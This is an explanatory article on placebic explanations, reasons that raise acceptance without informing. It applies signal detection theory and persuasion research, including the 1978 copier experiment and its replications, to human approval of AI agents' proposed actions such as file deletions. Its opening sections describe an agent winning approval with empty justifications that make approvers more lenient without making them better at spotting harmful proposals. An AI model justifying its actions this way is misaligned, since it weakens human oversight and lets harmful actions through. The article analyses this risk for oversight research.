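# Placebic explanations: AI justifications that raise acceptance whether or not they are correct

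## What it means for a reason to raise acceptance without informing

A placebic explanation is a statement that has the form of a reason, usually with a "because" in it, but adds no information relevant to the decision. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let them go first. It matters for AI because some AI systems now ask a person for permission before they act. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, might ask to delete a folder of files "because they are no longer needed". The person sees that there is a reason and clicks "approve".

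The reason "no longer needed" is empty if the agent would have written it whether or not the deletion was a mistake. An agent that proposes to delete files has already classed them as unneeded, so the reason restates the request. A more informative reason would be "a script rebuilds these files every night, no program has opened them since March, and Sunday's backup holds a copy," because any of those three claims could be false and the approver can check them.

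Probability theory gives the point an exact form. The odds that a proposal is sound, once the approver has read the reason, are

odds after = odds before × P(reason | sound) / P(reason | harmful).

If 90 of 100 proposals are sound, the odds that a given proposal is sound are 9 to 1. If an agent attaches the same sentence to every proposal, the odds stay at 9 to 1, because the sentence is equally likely to accompany a sound proposal or a harmful one. If the agent attached the sentence to all 90 sound proposals but only 2 of the 10 harmful ones, the odds for a proposal with the sentence would rise to 45 to 1. Whether a reason informs therefore depends on when the agent gives it as well as on its wording. "They are no longer needed" would inform an approver who knew that the software permits the phrase only after checking for programs that still use the files.

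Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) brought the term to AI systems in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They counted an explanation as placebic if it told users no more about the algorithm than they could already infer. One of their examples, from a mock diet app, was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) define placebic explanations as ones that look explanatory but fail to improve understanding. The drawback of this second definition is that it settles in advance whether such explanations are useful. If they are defined by their content, experiments can test their effects.

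Here, a justification is the reason, true or false, that a person or an AI system gives for a recommendation or proposed action. The approver is the person who must accept or reject that recommendation or action. Accepting one that is incorrect or harmful is a wrong acceptance, which much of the literature calls over-reliance. A placebic justification, such as "these files are unneeded", can be true. A false justification isn't always placebic, since an invented backup date misleads the approver but also gives them something to look up.

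People wrongly accept what machines propose even when no reason comes with it, a tendency usually called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, for example by approving a bad deletion. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) separates a weak form, in which users never consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A placebic explanation might contribute to either, though the weak form is easier to picture because a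 reason on the screen can make looking further seem unnecessary.

### Four things a reason can change

When researchers report that an explanation "worked", they may mean that people found it satisfying, said they trusted the system more, accepted more of its output, or made more accurate decisions. In experiments, these outcomes can occur without one another, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

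Satisfaction is the easiest effect for an explanation to produce. Shymanski, Brue and Sen had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. Participants given empty explanations rated them about as satisfying as others rated useful ones, but those given useful explanations made smaller errors on a later test.

Stated trust is an attitude that people report on a questionnaire, whereas acceptance is behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separately recorded whether participants flagged errors in a chain of reasoning, whether they agreed with its verdict, and how much they said they trusted the system.

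A rise in confidence or acceptance does not guarantee better decisions. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, they answered 48.8% correctly, although their confidence had gone up. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, similarly concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to make decisions more accurate.

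### Discrimination and response bias

Even accuracy, the most demanding of these outcomes, reflects both an approver's ability to tell sound proposals from harmful ones (discrimination) and their readiness to say yes whatever the proposal's quality (response bias). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for human oversight of AI.

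The model assumes that each proposal leaves the approver with some impression of how sound it is. Impressions of sound proposals form one bell curve and impressions of harmful proposals form another, equally wide but centred lower. The curves overlap, so mistakes are unavoidable. The approver sets a cut-off and approves whatever lies above it. Let H be the share of sound proposals that the approver approves, and F the share of harmful ones. Then

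d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a distance on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination is d', the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias is c, the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A c of zero is neutral, and a negative c means that the approver leans towards yes.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. Other works, including *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), count a caught error as the "hit". This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c in those works indicates a tendency to reject.

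To illustrate what the measures are for, suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, 90 sound and 10 harmful. The approver judges them first without reasons, then again with a reason attached to each.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved (of 90) | 72 (H = 0.80) | 81 (H = 0.90) |
| Harmful proposals approved (of 10) | 4 (F = 0.40) | 6 (F = 0.60) |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 85 |
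| Discrimination, d' | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Response bias, c | −0.29 | −0.77 |

Accuracy rises from 78% to 85% with the reasons, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would keep them. But the approver is no better at telling good proposals from bad, and d' has fallen slightly. The approver is just more willing to say yes. Because nine in ten proposals are sound, approving more of them produces more correct decisions, but it also lets through 50% more harmful actions.

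The improvement depends on the share of proposals that are sound. With these values of H and F, reasons raise accuracy only if that share is more than two thirds. At an even split, accuracy would fall from 70 to 65. An approver who approved all 100 proposals in the original mix without reading them would score 90, better than either run in the table, but would let through every harmful action.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on what the errors cost. In the example, reasons save nine wrong refusals and add two wrong acceptances, so they do net damage once a wrong acceptance costs more than four and a half times as much as a wrong refusal. For a refused clean-up against a deleted customer database, the ratio is surely far higher. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for the best cut-off. Applied to approvals, it tells the approver to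 reject when the evidence is at least β* times likelier to come from a harmful proposal than from a sound one, with

β* = (share sound / share harmful) × (what is at stake in a sound proposal / what is at stake in a harmful one).

With equal stakes and nine sound proposals for each harmful one, β* is 9. An approver with a d' of 1.10 who followed that rule would approve about 93% of the harmful proposals and have an overall accuracy of just over 90%. If the stakes are nine times as high for a harmful proposal as for a sound one, β* is 1 and the best c is zero. Leniency is therefore not a fault in itself, but it should depend on the base rate and the stakes, and a "because" that carries no information doesn't change either of them.

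Something close to this pattern appeared in laboratory research well before modern AI. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students monitor simulated flights, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The gauges were always right, and the students who used the aid knew this. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But they did much worse when the aid failed, which is when the human was there to help. They overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid missed, compared with 0.18 for unaided students, and followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

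Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured d' and c directly. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. Compared with people who had no AI, c was lower by 0.19 for those who saw a bare recommendation and by 0.34 for those who also saw an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their c was no different. The study provides only limited evidence about approvals. The explanation came with cues about the AI's uncertainty, so its own share of the shift is unclear. Also, c in this study measures readiness to say that a theme is present, which is related to readiness to agree with the AI but not identical to it.

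Approvers also don't always start out too lenient. Across ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, Berger and colleagues found people reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. If the AI is more accurate than such people are, pushing them to accept its answers more often would improve results even if they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the people in these datasets had already formed their own judgments, whereas someone approving an agent's file deletions may have no prior opinion to defend.

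### What people expect of required justifications

People who want AI systems to justify themselves mostly expect the reasons to inform. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the hope that an explanation will help the responsible human know when to trust a suggestion and when to be sceptical, for instance because the explanation makes no sense. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, similarly requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly and override it, and that they remain aware of automation bias. In signal detection terms, this is a prediction that d' will rise, with approvers accepting more of the sound proposals and fewer of the harmful ones.

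The rival expectation is that reasons mainly persuade, so that c, the threshold for accepting, falls and approvers accept more correct and incorrect outputs alike. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations raised acceptance whether or not the AI was right. Eiband and colleagues quote the researcher Adrian Weller's worry that a company might offer empty explanations to soothe its users. *Beyond Accuracy* raises another possibility, that a longer list of asserted steps might invite doubt and make an overseer more willing to reject.

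A single justification can both inform and persuade. The acceptance rates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) imply that one-sided explanations did both, although the paper calls them "persuasive but not informative". Compared with participants who saw no explanation, those who saw a one-sided case for the answer were more willing to accept answers (c fell from about −0.18 to −0.42) and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (d' rose from about 0.16 to 0.44). These figures are rough, since each group had 25 participants, and people with a d' of 0.44 are still poor judges of whether an answer is correct.

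Both expectations predict that approvers will accept more sound proposals. They differ only on harmful proposals, which are rare in ordinary use. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, a log of 1,000 decisions contains about ten, too few to distinguish an F of 0.40 from an F of 0.60 reliably. An approver who accepts all ten has an F of 1, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, making F 10.5/11, or about 0.95. Researchers get around the shortage of harmful proposals by planting errors. An organisation that tracks only its approval rate cannot tell which of the two effects caused a rise after it began requiring reasons.

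## The copy-machine experiment and its replication record

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, asked whether people who appear to act thoughtfully have taken in the relevant part of what they were just told. Their first experiment involved 120 adults using a copying machine at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. An experimenter sat at a library table with a view of the machine. When someone had put down their papers and was about to pay, the experimenter came over, said they had either 5 or 20 pages to copy, and asked to go first.

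People were randomly assigned to hear one of three versions of the request. The first was only "May I use the xerox machine?" The second added an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and the third added a real one, "because I'm in a rush".

The favour counted as small if the person at the machine had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and big if they had fewer. Asking to copy five pages was therefore a big favour if the other person had two. The experimenters approached nobody when there was a line, although many retellings have the experimenter jumping a queue. They left at least five minutes between one person and the next.

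| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Big favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |
| Both together | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was big.

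### The script account

The researchers explained this pattern with the idea of a script, a familiar sequence of events that people can go through without attending to the details. They wrote the script here as "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". A person following it notices that the request includes a reason and complies, whatever the reason is.

A person who is mindless in this sense must still take in enough to recognise the situation. They skip the substance because they have met the same structure many times and assume this time is no different.

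If people listen closely, they should treat "I have to make copies" like a request with no reason, since everyone at a copier is there to make copies. If they follow a script, they should treat it like the real reason. Langer and colleagues expected people to follow the script only for small favours. When a favour took some effort, they expected people to start listening, so that only the real reason would still work.

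They tested this with two planned contrasts, which are comparisons chosen to match the predictions. For small favours, the two groups that heard a reason differed significantly from the group that heard none (F(1, 114) = 6.35, p < .05), meaning that a gap this large would arise less than one time in 20 if the wording had no effect. For big favours, the difference between the real reason and the other two wordings fell short of significance (F(1, 114) = 2.83, with p between .05 and .10), so even the finding that people paid attention to the reason when the favour was big was tentative.

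The other two experiments applied the idea to mail. In one, the researchers sent a pointless five-item questionnaire, with questions such as whether the subway or the bus was more enjoyable, to 40 Manhattan physicians and 40 people from the telephone directory. The cover letter either asked or demanded that the recipient return it, and was either signed or unsigned. The researchers reasoned that signed requests and unsigned demands would look normal to people used to a lot of correspondence. Among physicians, 55% returned the questionnaire when the letter had a normal form and 32% when it did not. In the directory sample, 20% returned it when the letter had a normal form and 37% when it did not. The researchers suggested afterwards that office workers might be used to different kinds of letter.

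For the last experiment, they first collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets to establish the normal form, and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only for its own return to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten who received it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who received another form. The difference (t(38) = 1.78) is significant only on a one-sided test. Most of those who received the "wrong" form still returned it, which is a reasonable response to a colleague's request for a sheet of paper, with or without a script.

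### How much 120 people can show

The copier experiment's famous result comes from 30 people. Nine of 15 (60%) agreed to the request when given no reason, and 14 of 15 (93%) agreed when given an empty one, a difference of five people.

A standard error gives a rough idea of how far such a gap could move by chance if someone ran the study again. For a difference between groups, it is

standard error = √[sum of p(1 − p)/n over the groups],

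where p is the share who agreed and n the number of people in the group. The true difference will usually lie within two standard errors of the observed one. For small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, so the data are compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 5 points to about 60. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives the comparison a two-sided p-value of 0.08. The planned contrast looks firmer because it adds the people who heard a real reason to those who heard an empty one. It is good evidence that reasons helped with small favours, but weaker evidence that the empty reason did so by itself.

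When small and large favours are combined, the gain from giving an empty reason falls to 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. This result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit, or a modest loss.

The theory's most distinctive claim is that an empty reason helps with small favours but not with big ones. In the experiment, the empty reason raised compliance by 33 percentage points for small favours and by zero for big ones. The difference between those two gains has a standard error of 19 points, so the experiment does not establish that the empty reason's effect depends on the size of the favour. Langer and colleagues' analysis of variance found effects of the wording, the size of the favour and the experimenter, but they reported no interaction between wording and size. They gave the overall effect of wording as F(2, 108) = 3.02, p < .05, but that F value corresponds to a p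 of about 0.053, so even this effect was marginal. The size of the favour had a far larger effect than the wording, with 83% of people granting a small favour and 30% granting a big one.

The near-identical 93% and 94% are also hard to interpret, because when almost everyone agreed, a real reason had hardly any room to do better than an empty one. A real reason might be much more persuasive in a situation where the empty one persuaded only half of those who heard it. So the small-favour row does not show that people are indifferent to a reason's content.

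The researchers also did not randomly assign the size of the favour, which depended partly on how much each person had brought to copy. People with a lot to copy may differ from people with little to copy in how rushed they are or what they do for a living. The experimenter counted the person's copies only after hearing the answer, and the man who ran half the sessions knew the hypotheses. The woman who ran the other half did not know them, and the pattern of results did not differ detectably between the two, which is somewhat reassuring. But each experimenter tested only 60 people across six conditions, so only a very large difference would have been detectable.

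The effect may still be real, but with groups of 15, a gap of this kind has to reach about 28 points to be statistically significant, so any significant effect found in a study this small will be large. If the true effect is moderate, the published figure exaggerates it.

### How the big-favour row disappeared

The best-known misreading is in a 2003 article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, based on his Nobel lecture. He wrote that requests without a reason "were rejected", while almost any statement with "the general form of an explanation was accepted". The linguist Mark Liberman rebutted this in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009). Requests without a reason succeeded 37.5% of the time overall and 60% of the time for small favours. Requests with an empty reason succeeded 50% of the time overall and 24% of the time for big favours.

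Liberman thought Kahneman's main fault was turning a difference between groups, where some people in each said yes and some said no, into a rule about how people behave. He considered this worse than taking a flawed experiment at face value. One commenter replied that a passing mention in a review need not include every detail, and that Kahneman was evidently thinking of small favours, the only ones for which there was an effect. That defence doesn't quite work, because most people asked for a small favour without a reason still agreed, so it is wrong to say that such requests "were rejected".

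Popular accounts usually report the percentages for small favours and omit the rest. Irrational Labs, a behavioural science consultancy, reports the 93% and the 60% but no figures for big favours, though it does question the sample size. *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) quotes a popular book by Cialdini, Goldstein and Martin on the "unique motivational influence of the word *because*". A few accounts are more careful. An article on the website Silicon Canals reports the results for both small and big favours and adds that the difference for big favours was not statistically significant.

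The missing row matters when applying the experiment to consequential approvals. Deleting a company's files is closer to a big favour than a small one, and for big favours the empty reason did not increase compliance. Taken at face value, the 1978 data are better evidence for than against the idea that people see through empty reasons when something is at stake. A separate, much larger body of research covers how far involvement makes people examine an argument.

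### Folkes's challenge and the reply

If the script account is right, it shouldn't matter whether a reason is good or bad, at least when the favour is small. Valerie Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested this at the copying machine by comparing reasons the person asking could control with reasons they could not. In the first study, with 82 people, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so the people at the copier must have noticed what the reason was.

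Two further copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, included the 1978 wordings. Neither reproduced the original pattern, and requests with controllable reasons got less compliance than the original requests. In a fourth study, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and interpreted the resulting pattern of compliance as a sign of in-depth processing.

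These results are strong evidence against the idea that any reason introduced by "because" raises compliance, but weaker evidence about empty reasons. "I don't want to wait" is a bad reason but not a placebic one, because the listener learns from it that the person asking has no particular need to go first. People may well respond to that information and still be swayed by a reason that contains none. The failures to replicate are also weak evidence on their own. With 42 people split among several wordings, each wording was tested on perhaps a dozen, which could easily miss a real effect of moderate size.

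Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal in 1985. They saw nothing in Folkes's results to change their position that "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." This was consistent with their 1978 prediction that people would attend to a reason once a favour took effort. But the theory then depends entirely on the interaction between reason and effort, which their experiment measured least well. It is also hard to refute unless it specifies in advance when people will be mindless. The 1978 paper proposed that people would start to think when a response took effort or a message had an unfamiliar structure. Neither condition obviously explains why someone would reject "I don't want to wait" and accept "I feel really sick".

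Langer's later work broadened the concept of mindlessness further. In the 1978 account, people formed a script by meeting a situation many times. In *Matters of mind* (1992), Langer held that mindlessness could follow from a single exposure, for instance when information comes from an authority, is stated in absolute terms, or seems irrelevant at first. This is a different claim, and the copy-machine experiment cannot support both equally well.

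### Later tests

Heino and colleagues compiled the replication record while preparing their own trial. They separated two claims that researchers tend to treat as one. The "naïve because-heuristic" is the claim that reasons increase compliance, and the "weak" version is that they do so only when the favour seems small.

They found one published direct replication, by Key and colleagues (2009). They also found two conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different procedure, by Slugoski (1995) and Pollock and colleagues (1998). To compare the results, they converted them to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The final row of the table comes from the means in their own trial.

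| Study | Comparison | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Reasons against none, small favour | 0.87 |
| | Reasons against none, big favour | 0.13 |
| Folkes | All reasons pooled, against none | −0.03 |
| Slugoski | Reasons against none, requests people saw as small | 0.15 |
| | Reasons against none, requests people saw as large | 0.21 |
| Pollock and colleagues | Reasons against none, small request | 0.22 or 0.43 |
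| Key and colleagues | Empty reason against none | 0.67 |
| | Real reason against none | 0.69 |
| Heino and colleagues | Text messages with a reason against plain reminders | 0.04 |

There are two figures for Pollock and colleagues, with and without an additional persuasion group. The figure for Folkes can mislead because it averages good reasons with bad ones. If "I feel really sick" raises agreement and "I don't want to wait" lowers it, the average can be near zero even though the reasons strongly affect agreement.

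Key and colleagues provide the best support for the original finding. Their empty reason did about as well as a real one, and both did clearly better than no reason. However, they had to exclude 34 of their 163 participants, which can shift a result if the exclusions fall unevenly across the groups. Slugoski's figures do not support the weak version of the heuristic, because reasons helped slightly more with large requests (0.21) than with small ones (0.15). That difference is too small to mean much, but it is nothing like the drop from 0.87 to 0.13.

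Heino and colleagues' own trial is the largest of the tests, though its setup is quite different from the copier experiment. Students at Finnish vocational schools had agreed to wear an accelerometer, a small device that records movement, for a week. The researchers sent 273 of them a daily text message. Half received a plain reminder, and the rest received one that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious" or "Because the study wouldn't succeed without your help". Students who received reasons wore the device for an average of 4,550 minutes over the week and the others for 4,480, a difference of about ten minutes a day. Using an equivalence test, the researchers ruled out an effect larger than a d of 0.3 in either direction.

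This is good evidence against the naïve version but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't settle much about the weak one. Wearing a device all day for a week may not feel like a small favour. The students had already agreed to do it, so the reason had no new decision to influence. Some messages arrived after students had left the house, and about a quarter of those who answered a follow-up question had read them on fewer than four mornings. The researchers also decided to recruit a second wave after seeing no difference in the first, so they relied on Bayesian methods, which depend less on when data collection stops. They concluded that there was reason to regard work on the because-heuristic as a "degenerating research programme", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a line of research whose supporters keep it going by explaining away its failures.

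No large, close replication of the copier experiment seems to exist. This is odd, because textbooks and business writers have cited the study for almost 50 years and the sample needed is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as big as the one in the 1978 data, a replication would need about 190 people in the four groups that received no reason or an empty one. The original had 80 in those groups. If the true interaction is half as big, a replication would need nearly 900.

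The record suggests that giving a reason, even an empty one, can sometimes make people more likely to grant a small request, though the effect is probably much smaller than 33 points. The evidence that empty reasons stop helping with larger requests is weaker than the matching 24% compliance rates suggest.

### Whether compliance was mindless

If a large replication reproduced the original results, it would show that an empty reason changes what people do, but the script would be only one of several possible explanations.

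The words "I have to make copies" may carry some information, because "have to" expresses an obligation and a listener could reasonably infer that the person is under some pressure. Kahneman's summary misquotes the line as "because I want to make copies", which removes this hint. On Folkes's account the change would matter, because people complied less when the reason was controllable, and a want is more controllable than an obligation. Nobody appears to have tested the two wordings against each other. If people complied more with "have to" than with "want to", they would be responding to the meaning of the phrase.

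Politeness could also explain the results. Someone who gives a reason, even a poor one, acknowledges that they are asking for something and owe the other person an explanation. A bare "May I use the xerox machine?" can seem presumptuous. A person at the copier might notice that the reason is empty and still let the stranger go first, because the stranger has made an effort and five pages take little time. When the favour is big, courtesy is no longer enough. Politeness would therefore produce the same results as the script account, even if everyone were fully attentive.

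Liberman suggested other possible explanations. The requests with a reason were longer than the one without, so length may have affected the result. The empty reason was also so silly that people may have granted a small favour out of pity, bemusement or reluctance to argue.

Langer and colleagues conceded that their studies might show only that people were not thinking about what the researchers assumed they were thinking about. Because a person at a copier could have been thinking about any number of things, the researchers left the stronger claim, that people's minds were relatively blank, as a conjecture until someone devised a better method.

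One approach is to make people inattentive deliberately. *Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework* (2017) describes research on fear-then-relief, in which people get a sudden fright that proves to be a false alarm. Some found an apparent parking ticket that was actually an advert for a hair product. Others heard a whistle while jaywalking and turned to see a prankster instead of a police officer. People were then more willing to fill in a burdensome questionnaire or give money to an orphanage, which researchers usually attribute to brief mindlessness after the relief. But relief may also put people in a generous mood, so compliance alone again doesn't establish that mindlessness was the cause.

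The copier experiment recorded only a yes or a no, but recording what people notice is more informative. In *Mindlessly Polite* (2017), petitioners asked students to sign a demand that every student should be free to choose which public transport to take to university, a right they already had. The petitioners counted signatures and noted whether each student asked a question or raised a concern that showed a basic understanding of the text. A question is good evidence that the student was listening. Silence is an imperfect sign of inattention, because someone who signs without comment may have seen that the petition is nonsense and kept quiet to be kind.

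How far the result should generalize depends on which of these explanations is right. If people follow a script in which any reason will do, an empty justification from a computer program might trigger that script as readily as one from a stranger. If they were being polite to someone standing in front of them, there is less reason to expect the same response to text on a screen.

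## Stakes, involvement and attention to argument quality

The copy-machine experiment gave only tentative evidence that people pay attention to the reason for a request once the favour is big. Persuasion researchers tested the underlying idea more thoroughly by varying how much a proposal would affect the audience and how good the arguments for it were. They then looked at who responded to the difference in argument quality.

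### Motivation and ability

The best-known theory from this work is the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means careful thought about the merits of a proposal. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want correct opinions but cannot scrutinise every message they receive. How much thought they give a message depends on their motivation and ability.

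People are more motivated to think when an issue affects them, when they are personally responsible for the judgement, or when they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. To be able to think about a message, they must understand it, know enough about the subject and be reasonably free of distraction. A person with both motivation and ability weighs the arguments, and moves towards the proposal if they prompt mostly favourable thoughts or away from it if the thoughts are mostly unfavourable. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion.

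Someone who lacks either motivation or ability takes the peripheral route. They look for a cue, such as an expert source or a large number of arguments, that lets them reach an opinion without judging the reasons. If they find no cue, they keep the opinion they had. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and cues matter less as scrutiny increases.

People who are motivated to scrutinize an explanation still need enough knowledge to evaluate it. Suppose an AI agent asks to change a firewall rule and gives a technical reason. A network engineer who is worried about the change can evaluate the reason, but an equally worried accountant may have nothing to go on except that it sounds technical.

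### The comprehensive-exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor wanted advice on policy. The students then heard a recording arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. Half the students had read that any changes would come the following year, when they would still be there, and half that the changes would come in ten years. The researchers also told half the students that the recording was based on a report by a local high-school class, and the other half that the report came from a national commission led by a Princeton professor.

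Every recording contained eight arguments and was about the same length. The strong version cited data, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Afterwards the students gave their opinion of the exam. The table shows the averages as standard scores, so a difference of 1 is one standard deviation. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

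| Exam would begin | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments were about 1.1 standard deviations more persuasive than weak ones, while the expert source was only 0.1 more persuasive than the school class. Among the other students, the differences were 0.3 for argument strength and 0.7 for source. Whether students might have to take the exam interacted significantly with both argument strength and source, though the interaction with source barely passed the 5% threshold (F(1, 137) = 3.92, threshold 3.91).

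Although the students rated a policy rather than deciding whether to approve it, the pattern resembles the distinction between discrimination and response bias. Involvement made students better at telling good arguments from bad. For uninvolved students, an expert source made the exam more attractive whether the arguments were good (by 0.52) or bad (by 0.89). These students may still have paid some attention to the arguments. With about 18 students in each group, a gap of 0.3 could reflect no effect or a moderate one.

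Involved students did not remember more of the arguments than uninvolved students, and how much students remembered barely correlated with how much they agreed (r = 0.05 for strong arguments and −0.09 for weak ones). Petty and colleagues concluded that argument quality affects agreement through how people evaluate what they hear. So an approver who can repeat an AI agent's reason has not necessarily assessed it.

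Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann also found, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, that the quality of an advertisement's claims mattered more to involved readers, while a celebrity endorser mattered more to uninvolved ones. In *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects*, people watched a conversation in which one speaker was more visually prominent. Involved viewers responded to the arguments regardless of who stood out.

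### Whether people weigh arguments or count them

Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments constant because varying it had left an earlier study by the psychologist Shelly Chaiken (1980) open to two interpretations. Chaiken gave people either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. Involved people found six arguments more persuasive than two and were unaffected by the speaker's likeability. Uninvolved people were swayed by likeability but not by the number of arguments. This suggests that involved people were weighing the content, but Petty and colleagues pointed out that these people could simply have been counting the arguments.

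Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments in a 1984 experiment, again using a graduation exam that would begin either the next year or in ten years. The experiment compared three arguments with nine, according to Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*. A Japanese summary, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), reports that uninvolved students responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality. Involved students found the message more persuasive when it had additional strong arguments and less persuasive when it had additional weak ones. If the same holds for AI justifications, padding them with weak arguments will make inattentive approvers more likely to accept them and attentive approvers less likely.

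However, the evidence that people use length as a cue is mixed. The number of arguments did not affect how persuaded Chaiken's uninvolved participants were. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes another comparison of three and nine arguments, in which the researchers created involvement by letting students vote on their own final exam questions. Neither number nor involvement had a significant main effect. The arguments were of middling quality, which may explain why hearing more of them did not make involved students more persuaded. But if uninvolved students had used the number of arguments as a cue, it should have made some difference overall.

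Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model also has an effortful mode (systematic processing) and an easy one (heuristic processing), in which people apply learned rules such as "experts can be trusted" or "length means strength". The two modes can operate together, according to Simply Psychology's online guide *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, so a person may weigh an argument and still be swayed by its length. People also stop thinking once they feel confident enough. An approver who has watched an agent be right 200 times may reach that point before reading the 201st request.

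Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) objected that there is only one process. In their "unimodel", people reason from evidence to a conclusion in the same if-then way, whether the evidence is an expert's endorsement or a table of exam results. The difference is in how hard the evidence is to take in. In the classic experiments the cues were short and simple while the arguments were long and complex, so people who made little effort used the cues. According to Simply Psychology, they argued that the pattern reverses when the cue is the difficult part. If an expert's credentials take up several pages, they influence only people who are thinking hard.

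Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model reply that the same information can be a cue for one person and an argument for another. A tired patient may trust a doctor's title, while a patient facing major surgery looks into the doctor's record. Critics say this flexibility lets researchers explain almost any result after the fact, especially since they rarely measure elaboration directly.

The disagreement affects what to expect from shorter justifications. If the main obstacle is difficulty, even an approver who is not very involved should take in a brief, relevant argument. On Petty and Cacioppo's account, brevity helps people who have trouble following an argument more than it helps people who don't care to follow it.

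*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* also casts doubt on the two routes. In a Bayesian model, people combine the quality of an argument with the reliability of its source, much as probability theory recommends. Participants judged how strongly a fictitious character would believe a claim, and both factors affected their judgments whether or not the character was thinking carefully. This fits the Bayesian model better, but participants were predicting someone else's reaction and may have misjudged how a distracted person thinks.

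### What counts as a strong argument

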